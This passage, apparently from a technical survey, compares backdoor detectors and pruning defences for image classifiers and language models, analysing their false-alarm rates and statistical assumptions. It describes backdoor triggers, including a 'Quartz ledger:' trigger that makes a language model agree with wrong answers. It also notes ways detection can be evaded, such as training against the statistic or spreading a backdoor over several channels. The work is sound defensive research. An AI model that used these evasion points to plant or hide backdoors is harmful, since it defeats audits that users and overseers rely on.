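| Neural Cleanse, basic version | 36% | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Neural Cleanse, squared mask values | 56% | 64% | 100% | 28% |
| Neural Cleanse, lighter size penalty | 40% | 28% | 100% | 24% |
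| Neural Cleanse, trigger success of 50% | 36% | 16% | 88% | 4% |

The new detector met a stricter standard, since it also had to name a correct source class. It was faster too, taking about 700 seconds per model against 900. No single cut-off would let Neural Cleanse separate the clean models from those with a chessboard trigger and one source class, because the two groups' highest anomaly indices overlapped.

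However, Xiang and colleagues ran this comparison and chose conditions that favour their own method. Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger works on images from all other classes, and it did well when that was true. Its search normally continues until the trigger works on more than 99 per cent of images, but Xiang and colleagues stopped it at 80 or 50 per cent.

The comparison also changes both the score and the test. The new detector scores each pair of classes, which is probably the main reason it succeeds with a single source class. A trigger that has to work on all nine other classes can be large even when a backdoor exists for one of them. Applying the median rule to the same 90 scores would show what the p-value contributes, but Xiang and colleagues do not report such a test.

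The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that flagged 5 per cent of clean models would still have a 28 per cent chance of flagging none of 25. The results at a significance level of 0.2 are more informative: about five of the 25 clean models should have raised an alarm, but the five variants each flagged between none and two. The p-values were therefore too high. Xiang and colleagues explain that the clean scores included fewer extreme values than a Gamma curve predicts. Dependence between the scores may also have contributed. If one class is easy to reach from all the others, the nine pairs that lead to it score high together, and the largest of 90 such scores tends to be lower than the largest of 90 independent ones. In this experiment the errors made the detector flag fewer clean models than intended, so the significance level was not the actual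 false alarm rate.

### MM-BD: one score per class and no images

Running a search for every pair of classes becomes impractical when there are many classes, since a model with 1,000 classes has 999,000 pairs. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) kept the p-value but returned to one score per class. Miller and Kesidis are also among its authors, so it is the same group's follow-up, not an independent test of the idea.

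MM-BD scores each class by its maximum margin. The margin is the network's raw output for that class minus its highest output for any other class. MM-BD starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the margin as large as possible. It does this from 30 starting points and keeps the largest result. The final image need not resemble anything, so the user needs no clean images and no assumption about what the trigger looks like.

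Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target class to have an unusually large margin because of how networks learn. Pictures of birds differ in species, angle and light, whereas the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image. The network overfits to this constant signal, which raises its output for the target class and lowers the others. MM-BD then sets aside the largest of the K margins, fits a Gamma curve to the rest and computes

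p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K − 1)

The exponent should strictly be K, because the test uses the largest of K scores. *L-RED* (2020), another detector with one score per class, uses K. With ten classes, this change would raise a p-value of 0.050 only to 0.055.

MM-BD detected between 73 and 100 per cent of backdoored models, depending on the dataset and the trigger. It also worked on kinds of trigger that detectors designed for other kinds missed. At a significance level of 0.05, it wrongly flagged 13 per cent of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models and 10 per cent of 30 clean traffic-sign models, but none of 30 clean models with a hundred classes or ten with two hundred.

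The user can lower the significance level, but the actual false alarm rate follows it only loosely. A separate count for CIFAR-10 gives these figures:

| Significance level | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 2% | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 82.3% |

To keep the actual false-alarm rate below 5 per cent, the user would have to set the level below 1 per cent. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the excess to the small number of scores, since a ten-class model leaves only nine for the fit. They mention no conditional fit, and omitting it would produce more false alarms. Suppose that ten clean scores follow an exponential distribution exactly and that the detector fits an exponential curve to the lowest nine as if they were a complete sample. At the 5 per cent level, the rule would then flag a calculated 17 per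 cent of clean models. With a hundred classes the figure is 7 per cent, which is consistent with the fewer false alarms on the larger datasets.

*ArcGen* (2025), which presents a competing detector, raises doubts about the score itself. It tested MM-BD on networks of several designs trained on ImageNet photographs and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC ranged from 0.94 for one design to 0.47 for another, which is no better than chance. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so a different significance level would not have improved these results.

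### Classes that score high by nature

The p-value depends on the assumption that all the scores of a clean model come from the same distribution. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) argue that this assumption is often false. A class with strong or unique features, such as a traffic sign unlike all the others, can have an extreme score even in a clean model. Yang and colleagues tested ten clean models per dataset, running each detector five times on each model. The table compares their false alarm rates with those from the MM-BD experiments.

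| Experiment | Clean models | Neural Cleanse | Xiang and colleagues | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 43% | 23% | 13% |
| Wang, Xiang and colleagues, traffic signs | 30 | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| Wang, Xiang and colleagues, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 10 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 28% | 38% | 14% |
| Yang and colleagues, traffic signs | 10 | 38% | 58% | 24% |
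| Yang and colleagues, TinyImageNet (40 classes) | 10 | 90% | 0% | 22% |

The detector that flagged none of 25 clean CIFAR-10 models in 2020 flagged 23 and 38 per cent in the later tests. The later tests used a different network design, and on the larger datasets in the MM-BD experiments the detector searched for only one trigger per target class to save time. The detector's own developers and their colleagues reported these figures, and they had no reason to make it look bad. MM-BD did better than Neural Cleanse with its cut-off of 2 in all six experiments, but its false-alarm rate was above 5 per cent in five of them.

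Fitting a better curve would not solve this problem, because an easily recognised class is a real outlier. In an extreme case, Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a clean model with a bonus for a large margin in one class, and MM-BD gave it a p-value of about one in a hundred billion. Training a clean model on far more images of one class than of the others also led to false alarms. A tiny p-value is evidence that the largest score does not fit the distribution of the others, but it does not show whether an attacker caused the difference.

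Yang and colleagues therefore change the score. From ten clean images per class, they identify the internal features that the network relies on to recognise the class, and they penalise the search for using those features. A harmless class then loses most of its margin, while a target class keeps the part that comes from the trigger. With this correction, MM-BD's false alarm rate fell from 14 to 4 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 24 to 14 per cent on traffic signs and from 22 to 12 per cent on TinyImageNet. Unlike the original MM-BD, the corrected version needs clean images.

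The same problem is more severe in language models. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined models that sort texts into a fixed set of classes, where the detector looks for words that push any text into a given class. In a classifier of film reviews, the word "masterpiece" can do this even without a backdoor. Among models that sorted questions into seven topics, a test on the uncorrected margins flagged all ten clean models and never identified the right target class in a backdoored one. After a similar correction, the test flagged one or two of the ten clean models, depending on the version, and found at least eight of ten backdoors of each type. The p-value was calculated the same way in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the score.

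Li, Yang and colleagues use the p-value only for models with at least five classes. A model with the classes "positive" and "negative" has two scores, and setting aside the larger leaves only one, which is too few to estimate a distribution. For such models they return to a fixed cut-off of 0.9 on the margin. The approach also fails if an attacker makes every class a target, because the model then has no clean scores to fit.

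### A distribution chosen for its results

The Gamma distribution is a convenient choice, but no theory requires trigger sizes or margins to follow it. The choice matters because the test depends on the far tail, where a clean model has few scores or none. Suppose that 90 clean scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. At a significance level of 0.05, the largest score raises an alarm above 1.81 if the fitted curve is normal, 2.02 if it is Gamma and 2.16 if it is log-normal, which has a somewhat heavier tail. If the scores are really log-normal, the Gamma cut-off flags about 12 per cent of clean models instead of 5 per cent. The three curves are similar in the middle, so it would be hard to tell from 81 scores which one is right.

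The backdoor detector in *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes a more pragmatic approach to this choice. The team behind it won the Rayan AI contest, an international competition hosted by Sharif University of Technology, overall. The detector came second in its own task, with an accuracy of 78 per cent against the winner's 79. The paper reports an accuracy of about 60 per cent for plain MM-BD.

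Their detector feeds clean images into the network and takes the activations after an early layer. It then adjusts these activations to make the network as confident as possible in a given class, with a penalty for activating other classes. This yields one score per class. The detector sets aside the largest score, fits an exponential distribution to the others and flags the model as backdoored if the p-value of the largest is below 0.08.

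Nafisi and colleagues tried all the candidate distributions in SciPy, a scientific computing library, and chose the exponential because it best separated clean from backdoored models. The curve that does this best may not be the one that best describes the clean scores. A poor fit to the clean scores can even improve the separation, for example if the curve's tail is so long that only a very extreme score raises an alarm.

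The formula for the exponential distribution shows what the rule amounts to. If the curve starts at zero, the probability of exceeding a score r is e^(−r/m), where m is the mean of the other scores. This falls below 0.08 when

r_max > 2.53 × m

The detector thus flags a model whose largest score is more than about two and a half times the average of the rest. If the software also estimates where the curve starts, the same factor applies to distances from the smallest score. Labelled examples determined this fixed cut-off on the ratio, much as Guo and colleagues used clean and backdoored models to arrive at 4 for AEVA.

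The false alarm rate cannot be 0.08 either, because Nafisi and colleagues describe no adjustment for the number of classes. If the scores of clean ten-class models followed the fitted exponential distribution, the largest score would have a p-value below 0.08 in 57 per cent of those models. A detector with that many false alarms could be at most 72 per cent accurate on a test set that was half clean. The reported accuracy is higher, so either the clean scores do not follow an exponential distribution or the test set was unbalanced. The contest report gives only the accuracy, so we cannot tell how many of the errors were false alarms.

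The organisers measured the detector's accuracy on models that the team had not seen, so the result is not just a product of trying many curves. But the tuning removes the main advantage of a fitted distribution, which was supposed to supply a cut-off without examples of clean and backdoored models. A user with a different network design or number of classes has no assurance that the factor of 2.53 still works.

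A detector's p-values are easy to check in principle, because among many clean models 5 per cent should have a p-value below 0.05 and 20 per cent below 0.2. By this standard, the class-pair detector gave too few alarms in its first test, and MM-BD gave too many on CIFAR-10. The check requires many clean models, which both detectors were designed to do without. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that a user who had a clean model for the same task could use it instead of the suspect one.

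## The case for measuring against known clean models

A fixed cut-off and a fitted distribution both compare a class with the other classes of the same network. Other researchers consider this a poor standard, because the components of a clean model already differ widely from one another. They instead use reference models that the user knows or trusts to be clean. The test then flags a class only if it scores higher than the same class does in clean models, so a traffic sign that stands out even in those models no longer raises an alarm.

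In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) gave clean ten-class image classifiers pictures that belonged to none of the ten classes, and the classifiers assigned far more of them to some classes than to others. In another experiment, they planted a backdoor in all ten classes, so no single class stood out. SODA, a detector that looks for an outlier among the class scores, did little better than guessing, while a comparison with clean models classified every model correctly.

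Wang, Xiang and colleagues object that a clean model could replace the suspect, but this applies only to reference models good enough to do so. Other reference models may be too inaccurate to replace it or may perform a different task, and some may belong to an inspector who never meant to use the suspect.

### Calibration on poorly trained clean models

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector for a user who has a few thousand clean images, too few to train a good classifier. The user trains up to 100 mediocre classifiers, called shadow models, with the same architecture as the suspect model. CBD then computes one score for the whole suspect model and compares it with the shadow models' scores.

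To compute the score, CBD takes one correctly classified image from each of the K classes and makes 1,024 copies of each image with random noise. It records what share of an image's copies the network assigns to each class, averages these shares over the K images, and keeps the largest average:

score = highest, over all classes, of the average share of noisy copies assigned to that class

Suppose a clean network has four classes and the noise never changes its answer. Each class receives a quarter of the copies, and the score is 0.25. If the network has a backdoor with a faint trigger, every image lies close to its own triggered version, which the network assigns to the target class. Noise can therefore push some copies into that class. If a third of the copies of the other three images land there, the target class's average share is (1 + 3 × ⅓) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

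The shadow models determine whether 0.5 is unusually high:

p = number of shadow models that score at least as high ÷ (number of shadow models + 1)

CBD raises an alarm if p is at most 0.05, so with 100 shadow models, no more than five may score as high as the suspect. This approach, called conformal prediction, uses only the ranking of the scores, so the user does not have to choose a Gamma or any other curve.

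### The bound on false alarms

If a clean suspect's score came from the same distribution as the 100 shadow scores, it would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. Six of those places raise an alarm, so the false alarm rate would average 5.9 per cent. An individual user's rate depends on which shadow models they happened to train. Xiang, Xiong and Li prove that it tends to be no higher than a random number drawn from the distribution

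Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l)

Here N is the number of shadow models, m is how many of the highest shadow scores the user discards, and l is 0.05 × (N − m + 1), rounded down. For 100 shadow models and no discarded scores, the distribution is Beta(6, 95), so a user can be 95 per cent sure that the false alarm rate is below about 10 per cent.

The proof assumes that the shadow scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and that shadow models tend to score at least as high as properly trained clean models. The second assumption is plausible because a network that has seen little data is more easily confused by noise, and the measured scores followed this pattern on all four datasets tested. This difference between the shadow models and the suspect helps prevent false alarms.

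The difference also causes CBD to miss backdoors, because a few shadow models have very high scores. Xiang, Xiong and Li therefore let the user discard the highest shadow scores, up to 20 per cent of the total. This raised the average detection rate for three common kinds of trigger from 77 to 89 per cent, but weakens the bound. The table gives the limits from the formula and the false alarm rates measured on CIFAR-10.

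| Shadow models | Scores discarded | Limit on the average false alarm rate | Limit with 95% confidence | Measured on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.9% | 10% | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 14.9% | 21% | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 24.8% | 32% | 25% |
| 10 | 2 | 27.3% | 51% | 25% |

More shadow models would not help much, since the limit approaches 24 per cent if the user always discards a fifth of the scores. Xiang, Xiong and Li describe the rise in false alarms as small. That is true of the traffic signs and house numbers they also tested, where CBD flagged no clean model at any setting, but not of CIFAR-10. They show that ten shadow models detect backdoors about as well as 100, but with only ten, the bound allows a user's false alarm rate to be as high as one half.

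The main experiment used 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each dataset, with faint random patterns as triggers.

| Dataset | Clean models flagged | Backdoors detected | Backdoors certain to be detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6% | 98% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet | 10% | 72% | 40% |

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and discarded shares, so a user who has to choose the settings in advance may do worse. The last column comes from a second theorem, which guarantees detection if

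trigger size < σ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, c is the cut-off score, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The guarantee holds only if the network assigns at least a share π of the noisy copies of any triggered image to the target class. With a cut-off of 0.4 and a π of 0.95, CBD is certain to detect any trigger smaller than 1.9σ. The guarantee is therefore useful against faint triggers that survive noise, but it does not cover triggers that noise destroys, such as a slight warping of the whole image, and CBD fails to detect these in practice.

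CBD also avoids the false alarms that unequal class sizes can cause in MM-BD. Xiang, Xiong and Li trained 20 clean models on 3,000 images per class and another 20 with 4,400 extra images of one class. The average score was 0.445 for the first group and 0.429 for the second, so the unequal classes did not raise the score.

### A separate standard for every token

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) treats each token as a component. The suspect is a fine-tune, a copy of a public base model that someone has trained further for a particular task. The auditor has the suspect's weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of the same base, but never runs the suspect.

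Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. In one of them, starting a question with "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. If training taught an early layer to react to the token "ledger", the change to the weights that process this token should affect it more than other tokens.

To measure this, Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect, which gives a matrix of differences, ΔW. The base model supplies a typical input vector x for each token at each layer, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The raw score of a token is

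raw score = average length of the vector ΔW × x

The average covers the matrices at one site, which is either the attention part of a layer or its feed-forward network.

Ranking tokens by raw score does not work, because the base model's structure makes some tokens sensitive to almost any further training. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found that their raw scores correlated at 0.78. A median rule that compares each token with the nearly 50,000 others in the same model would therefore tend to flag the same tokens in every fine-tune.

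Khilar instead compares each token with itself. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and subtracting one member of a pair from the other gives a set of raw scores that no backdoor has affected. Each token then gets a z-score at each site:

z = (raw score in the suspect − the token's mean over clean pairs) ÷ the token's standard deviation over clean pairs

Suppose one token has a raw score of 9 in the suspect model and also averages 9 over the clean pairs, so its z-score is 0. If "ledger" has a raw score of 4 but averages 1.5 over the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 5. In a test on three backdoored models, z-scores revealed a trigger token in all three and raw scores in none, although both were computed from the same weights.

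Ten pairs made from five models give only a rough estimate of each token's standard deviation. Among so many tokens, some will have a very small standard deviation by chance, which makes their z-scores huge. Khilar limits this by raising every standard deviation below the 20th percentile to that percentile.

A trigger may leave a trace at only one site, so Khilar takes each token's highest z-score over ten sites in the first nine layers. This gives every token ten chances to look extreme. Computing the same maximum for the clean pairs corrects for these extra chances and, unlike the p-value of the largest score, does not require the scores to be independent.

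The top-ranked token, ignoring punctuation and short fragments, was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight of them versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. Khilar had chosen the final statistic before inventing their triggers.

### False alarms caused by the learning rate

The same z-scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar sets the cut-off at the highest z-score found in clean models that were not used to compute the means and standard deviations. At first this rule flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step, and they scored 5 and 6 per cent above the cut-off.

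Smaller changes produced higher scores. Khilar explains a similar effect for layers that the fine-tune left untouched. In those layers, the difference between suspect and reference contains only the reference's changes, while the difference between two clean models contains the changes of both. A low learning rate probably causes a milder form of the same effect.

The remedy is to rescale each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean fine-tunes before subtracting. With this correction, the rule flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in the run. The fix is convincing for this mismatch, but six clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of, say, one in three.

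The cut-off can also rest on very little data. For a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it came from a single clean fine-tune. If two clean models come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher score, so a cut-off set by one clean model should flag about half of other clean models. If the cut-off is the highest score among n clean models, the expected share is 1 ÷ (n + 1). An auditor who wants a false alarm rate of 5 per cent therefore needs 19 held-out clean models, several times as many as the method needs for its z-scores.

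Khilar also tried to use the clean models to calibrate each site separately. The highest z-score that a clean model produced ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 across sites, so a noisy site could outweigh an informative one. Dividing each site's z-scores by its clean maximum reduced the number of ordinary triggers recovered from eight of eight to three of eight. It made the results worse for six of the nine kinds of attack tested and better for none.

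The calibration failed because the trigger shows at the noisiest sites. The noise and the trigger's signal both depend on how much a site changes during training, so the division removed both. The clean maxima were also unreliable, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models at the same site.

A difference in task harmed detection much less than a difference in learning rate. In an earlier experiment with six triggers, Khilar found all six whether the clean models were fine-tuned on the suspect model's task or an unrelated one. An auditor can therefore use reference models that were trained for a different task and couldn't replace the suspect.

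All these results come from one artificial task and from models with at most half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Khilar also froze the table that converts tokens into vectors, where a trigger might otherwise be easier to see. The method fails against an attacker who knows the statistic and trains the model to keep it low.

### Distances between whole models

Berta and colleagues designed their test for a consumer protection authority. The authority poses as a customer, orders a classifier from a company, and supplies the data and training instructions. It then checks the result for a semantic backdoor, which is triggered by a kind of natural picture rather than an added pattern. One test model sorted pictures of animals and vehicles correctly but labelled fruit and vegetables as horses.

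For comparison, the authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models with the same instructions and different random seeds. It measures the distance between two models by running both on the same pictures and comparing their outputs. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models. The median rule also uses a median as its measure of the centre, but takes it over classes instead of models.

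The authority chooses the cut-off that maximises a statistic called Youden's J on its own models:

J = share of backdoored models detected − share of clean models flagged

J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing. Berta and colleagues classified each of the 28 models with a cut-off chosen using the other 27. With ordinary test images, they reached a J of 0.86 on CIFAR-10, classifying 26 of the 28 models correctly, while SODA reached 0.07. On models trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, the distance test made no mistakes. With only 28 models, even a perfect result is compatible with a true J of 0.80.

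Berta and colleagues tried the test with five sets of images, five distance measures and four ways of summarising the distances. No set of images was best everywhere. On a classifier of 100 faces, the training images gave a J of 0.71, while specially generated images, which did well elsewhere, gave 0.07. The authority can at least choose a task on which the test works.

Youden's J also gives equal weight to missed backdoors and false alarms. Suppose one company in a hundred plants backdoors, and the test detects 93 per cent of them and flags 7 per cent of clean models. Fewer than one alarm in eight would be genuine. Berta and colleagues note that the authority can choose a different criterion, and an authority that expects few offenders would have to do so.

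*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the pattern of class scores instead of the models' outputs. Its detector, DFBScanner, reads only the final layer, which converts the network's internal features into a result for each class. For every class, it averages up to 62 measures, such as the average weight and the length of the weight vector, into one score. It then compares the suspect's list of class scores with the average list from clean models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns are identical.

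Suppose the average scores of four classes in clean models are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. A suspect model with the same scores has a similarity of 1 and passes, although its second class is an obvious outlier within the model. If the fourth class's score rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the similarity falls to 0.84. DFBScanner flags the model if 0.84 is below the cut-off, and names the class with the highest score as the target.

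In a benchmark of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, DFBScanner detected 97.2 per cent of the backdoors and flagged two of the clean models. On a larger set, it again detected 97.2 per cent of 4,320 backdoored models, but flagged 16 of 382 clean ones, or 4.2 per cent. DFBScanner never runs the network, so a check takes about a thousandth of a second. It also detected all 120 models in which every class was a target.

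Yu and colleagues found that the fixed cut-offs of Neural Cleanse and MM-BD were no longer optimal when the architecture or dataset changed, so they chose new ones for their comparison. DFBScanner also needs tuning, and they used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to select its measures and set a cut-off for each combination of architecture and dataset. When they left half of the attack types out of this set, the detection rate fell by at most two percentage points, so the settings carry over to new attacks better than to new architectures.

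### Where the reference models come from

The most extensive trials of reference sets took place in TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that analysing weights works best on smaller models when a reference set is available. It works much less well on large models, where an attacker has more room to hide a backdoor. The programme had more success on large models with trigger inversion, which takes far more computation.

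One TrojAI team trained a simple classifier to tell clean from backdoored models from their weights, with and without first subtracting the weights of a reference model. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 for one set of object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models. It made no difference for two sets of models that act in simulated environments. For another set of object detectors, the classifier did little better than chance with or without subtraction.

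Subtraction makes sense only if each weight has a counterpart in the reference model. Networks that start from different random weights can learn the same features but store them in a different order. For digit recognisers trained from different random weights, sorting the weights by size before the comparison raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Networks that started from the same public model already had corresponding weights, and sorting them reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture. The user therefore needs to know how the suspect model was initialised, which its supplier may not disclose.

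Other differences in training also matter. Reese and colleagues report that many TrojAI detectors still worked when the architecture and source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. Khilar's two false alarms fit this. Berta and colleagues expect the same problem if a company saves money by training for fewer passes than agreed. They consider such an alarm partly justified, because the customer did not get the promised model. That reasoning is useful to a consumer protection authority, but not to someone who wants to know whether a model from the internet contains a backdoor.

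The reference models must also be clean. CBD's user ensures this by training the shadow models from scratch on trusted images. Khilar's auditor relies on the public base model being clean. If an attacker had planted the backdoor in that base model, the suspect model and the reference fine-tunes would all inherit it, and subtracting one from another would largely remove the evidence.

Training reference models also takes a lot of computation. Berta and colleagues estimate that their method needs about a hundred times as much as training a single model. An authority can spread this computation over many inspections, but for a large language model it would be prohibitive.

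A user who has only the suspect model can try to derive reference models from it. One of the most successful TrojAI methods for this case used distillation, which trains new "student" models to imitate the suspect's outputs. If the suspect has a backdoor, its weights differ measurably from the students' weights, presumably because the students are trained without the trigger and so do not learn to respond to it.

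Someone who downloads many models for the same task can compare them with one another. Yu and colleagues tested this with DFBScanner by adding up to three backdoored models to groups of 11 to 25 clean ones of the same architecture and flagging the models least similar to the rest. With one backdoored model in each group, DFBScanner found all 18 and flagged one of 382 clean models. With three in each group, it found 51 of 54 and flagged no clean models. This is again an outlier test, applied to whole models, and it works only if most of the downloaded models are clean.

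## The case for acting on outliers without proof: pruning channels, neurons and attention heads

A user who rejects a model because of a false alarm loses the whole model. Some researchers avoid this risk by keeping the network and removing or repairing the outlying component, without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor. If the component carried the backdoor, the attack stops working, and if it was harmless, the user loses a little accuracy. On this view, the user can act on an outlier without ruling out a false alarm.

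The argument is strongest when the components are small. A ResNet-18, the image classifier in most of the experiments below, has about 4,800 channels. If the scores of a clean network followed a normal curve, a cut-off of three standard deviations on the high side would flag six or seven of them. This rule would be useless for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, since it would flag almost every clean network, but using it to prune channels, by setting their weights to zero, would remove only about one in 700. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) takes the same approach to language models, with the defender pruning neurons on suspicion of a backdoor alone.

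### Channels that amplify small changes

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the idea that a backdoor needs channels that react strongly to a small trigger. They describe a channel's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in the image. If the constant is 5, altering an image by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most 5.

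Their method, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), uses an upper bound on this constant. Let σ be the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch any input. The network's activation function never increases a distance, so the factors of successive layers multiply:

Lipschitz constant of channel k in layer l ≤ σ(channel k) × σ(layer l − 1) × … × σ(layer 1)

All channels in a layer share the factors of the earlier layers, so CLP needs only the first factor to compare them. It computes this factor from the channel's own weights after merging them with the rescaling step that follows (batch normalisation). The procedure therefore needs no images, and it takes about three seconds on an ordinary processor.

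CLP prunes every channel whose score exceeds

mean of the layer's scores + u × standard deviation of the layer's scores

Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and to 5 for Tiny ImageNet. To check the score, they added the trigger to test images and measured how much each channel's output changed. The change correlated strongly with the bound, and most of the channels with exceptionally large changes also had exceptionally high bounds.

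As u decreases, the rule prunes more channels. In most of the experiments, the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class, fell almost to zero well before accuracy began to fall. Any u between 3 and 5 worked against the Blended attack, which lays a faint picture over the whole image. The range of u that worked was narrowest for a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters training images but leaves their labels correct. At u = 0, the rule removes every channel above its layer's average, and the network's outputs become arbitrary.

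Zheng and colleagues call CLP robust to the choice of u and recommend values of 3 to 4 across architectures. However, the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the other architectures.

### Neurons that receive two kinds of input

Also in 2022, Zheng, Tang and colleagues proposed two pruning rules based on how neurons behave, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. A neuron's pre-activation is its output before the network applies the activation function. Over many clean images, these values roughly follow a normal curve. In a neuron that serves the backdoor, the values for poisoned images form a second bump away from the first.

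The first rule is for someone who has the poisoned training data but does not know which images are poisoned. It rescales each neuron's pre-activations to a standard deviation of 1 and computes their differential entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Among all distributions with this standard deviation, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, 1.42, so a second bump lowers it. If clean images give values around 0 and the poisoned tenth give values around 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, the entropy after rescaling is 1.02. The rule prunes neurons whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below the layer's mean.

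The second rule needs only the model and a few clean images. Batch normalisation keeps a record of the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's outputs during training. If some of the training images were poisoned, the record for a backdoor neuron covers both bumps, while the user's clean images reproduce only one. The score measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

log(s_rec ÷ s) + (s² + (m − m_rec)²) ÷ (2 × s_rec²) − ½

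Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation on the clean images, and m_rec and s_rec are the recorded values. The score is zero if the two pairs agree. In the example above, the recorded mean and standard deviation are 0.6 and 2.06, and the score is 0.38. The rule prunes neurons whose scores are more than u standard deviations above the layer's average. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Tiny ImageNet for both rules.

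The table gives averages over seven attacks, which differ slightly between CLP and the other two rules. Before pruning, the average attack success rate was between 90 and 99 per cent.

| Rule | Attack success left, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 | Attack success left, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy lost, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 2.8% | 0.7 points | 1.9% | 1.0 points |
| Entropy | 2.5% | 0.4 points | 2.8% | 1.3 points |
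| Batch-normalisation record | 3.2% | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 0.8 points |

These results support the claim that pruning removes little accuracy, although some cases were worse than the averages. On Tiny ImageNet, a trigger that imitates a reflection in a window still worked on 17 per cent of images after entropy pruning and on 24 per cent after pruning by the batch-normalisation record. CLP's largest accuracy loss was 3 points, on a trigger that differs from image to image. All the losses in the table come from backdoored models, so they do not show how much accuracy a clean model would lose under the same rules.

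### How many outliers the cut-off can catch

All three rules use the mean and standard deviation, so outliers can mask one another. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that k of a layer's K channels share one extreme score, the others share one ordinary score, and the two scores differ by d. Then:

mean = ordinary score + d × k ÷ K

standard deviation = d × √(k × (K − k)) ÷ K

distance of an extreme channel from the mean = d × (K − k) ÷ K

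Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

distance in standard deviations = √((K − k) ÷ k)

The difference d cancels out, so making the channels more extreme does not make them easier to catch. In a layer of 64 channels, a cut-off of 3 catches six equally extreme channels, which lie 3.11 standard deviations out, but misses all of them if there are seven, because they then lie only 2.85 out. The rule can flag equally extreme channels only if they number fewer than K ÷ (1 + u²).

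| Cut-off u | Most channels flagged in a layer of 64 | Most channels flagged in a layer of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 255 |
| 3 | 6 | 51 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9 | 0 | 6 |

At VGG-16's best value of 9, CLP cannot prune anything in that network's first two layers, which have 64 channels each.

The formula gives the best case for the rule because it ignores the variation among ordinary channels, which adds to the standard deviation. If the ordinary scores in a layer of 64 channels have a standard deviation of 1, six extreme channels must lie at least 12 units above the ordinary mean for a cut-off of 3 to flag them. If a seventh channel lies at the same distance, the rule flags none of them, whereas the MAD would give all seven an anomaly index of about 10.

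However, masking also has an advantage for someone who prunes without proof. The limit of K ÷ (1 + u²) applies to any set of scores, so the older rule with a cut-off of 3 can never remove more than a tenth of a layer. A MAD rule could prune nearly half of a layer, and it would remove more harmless channels if their scores were skewed. The older rule therefore protects accuracy but is less secure, because an attacker who spreads the backdoor over seven channels in a layer of 64 could escape it.

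### The rules on other attacks and architectures

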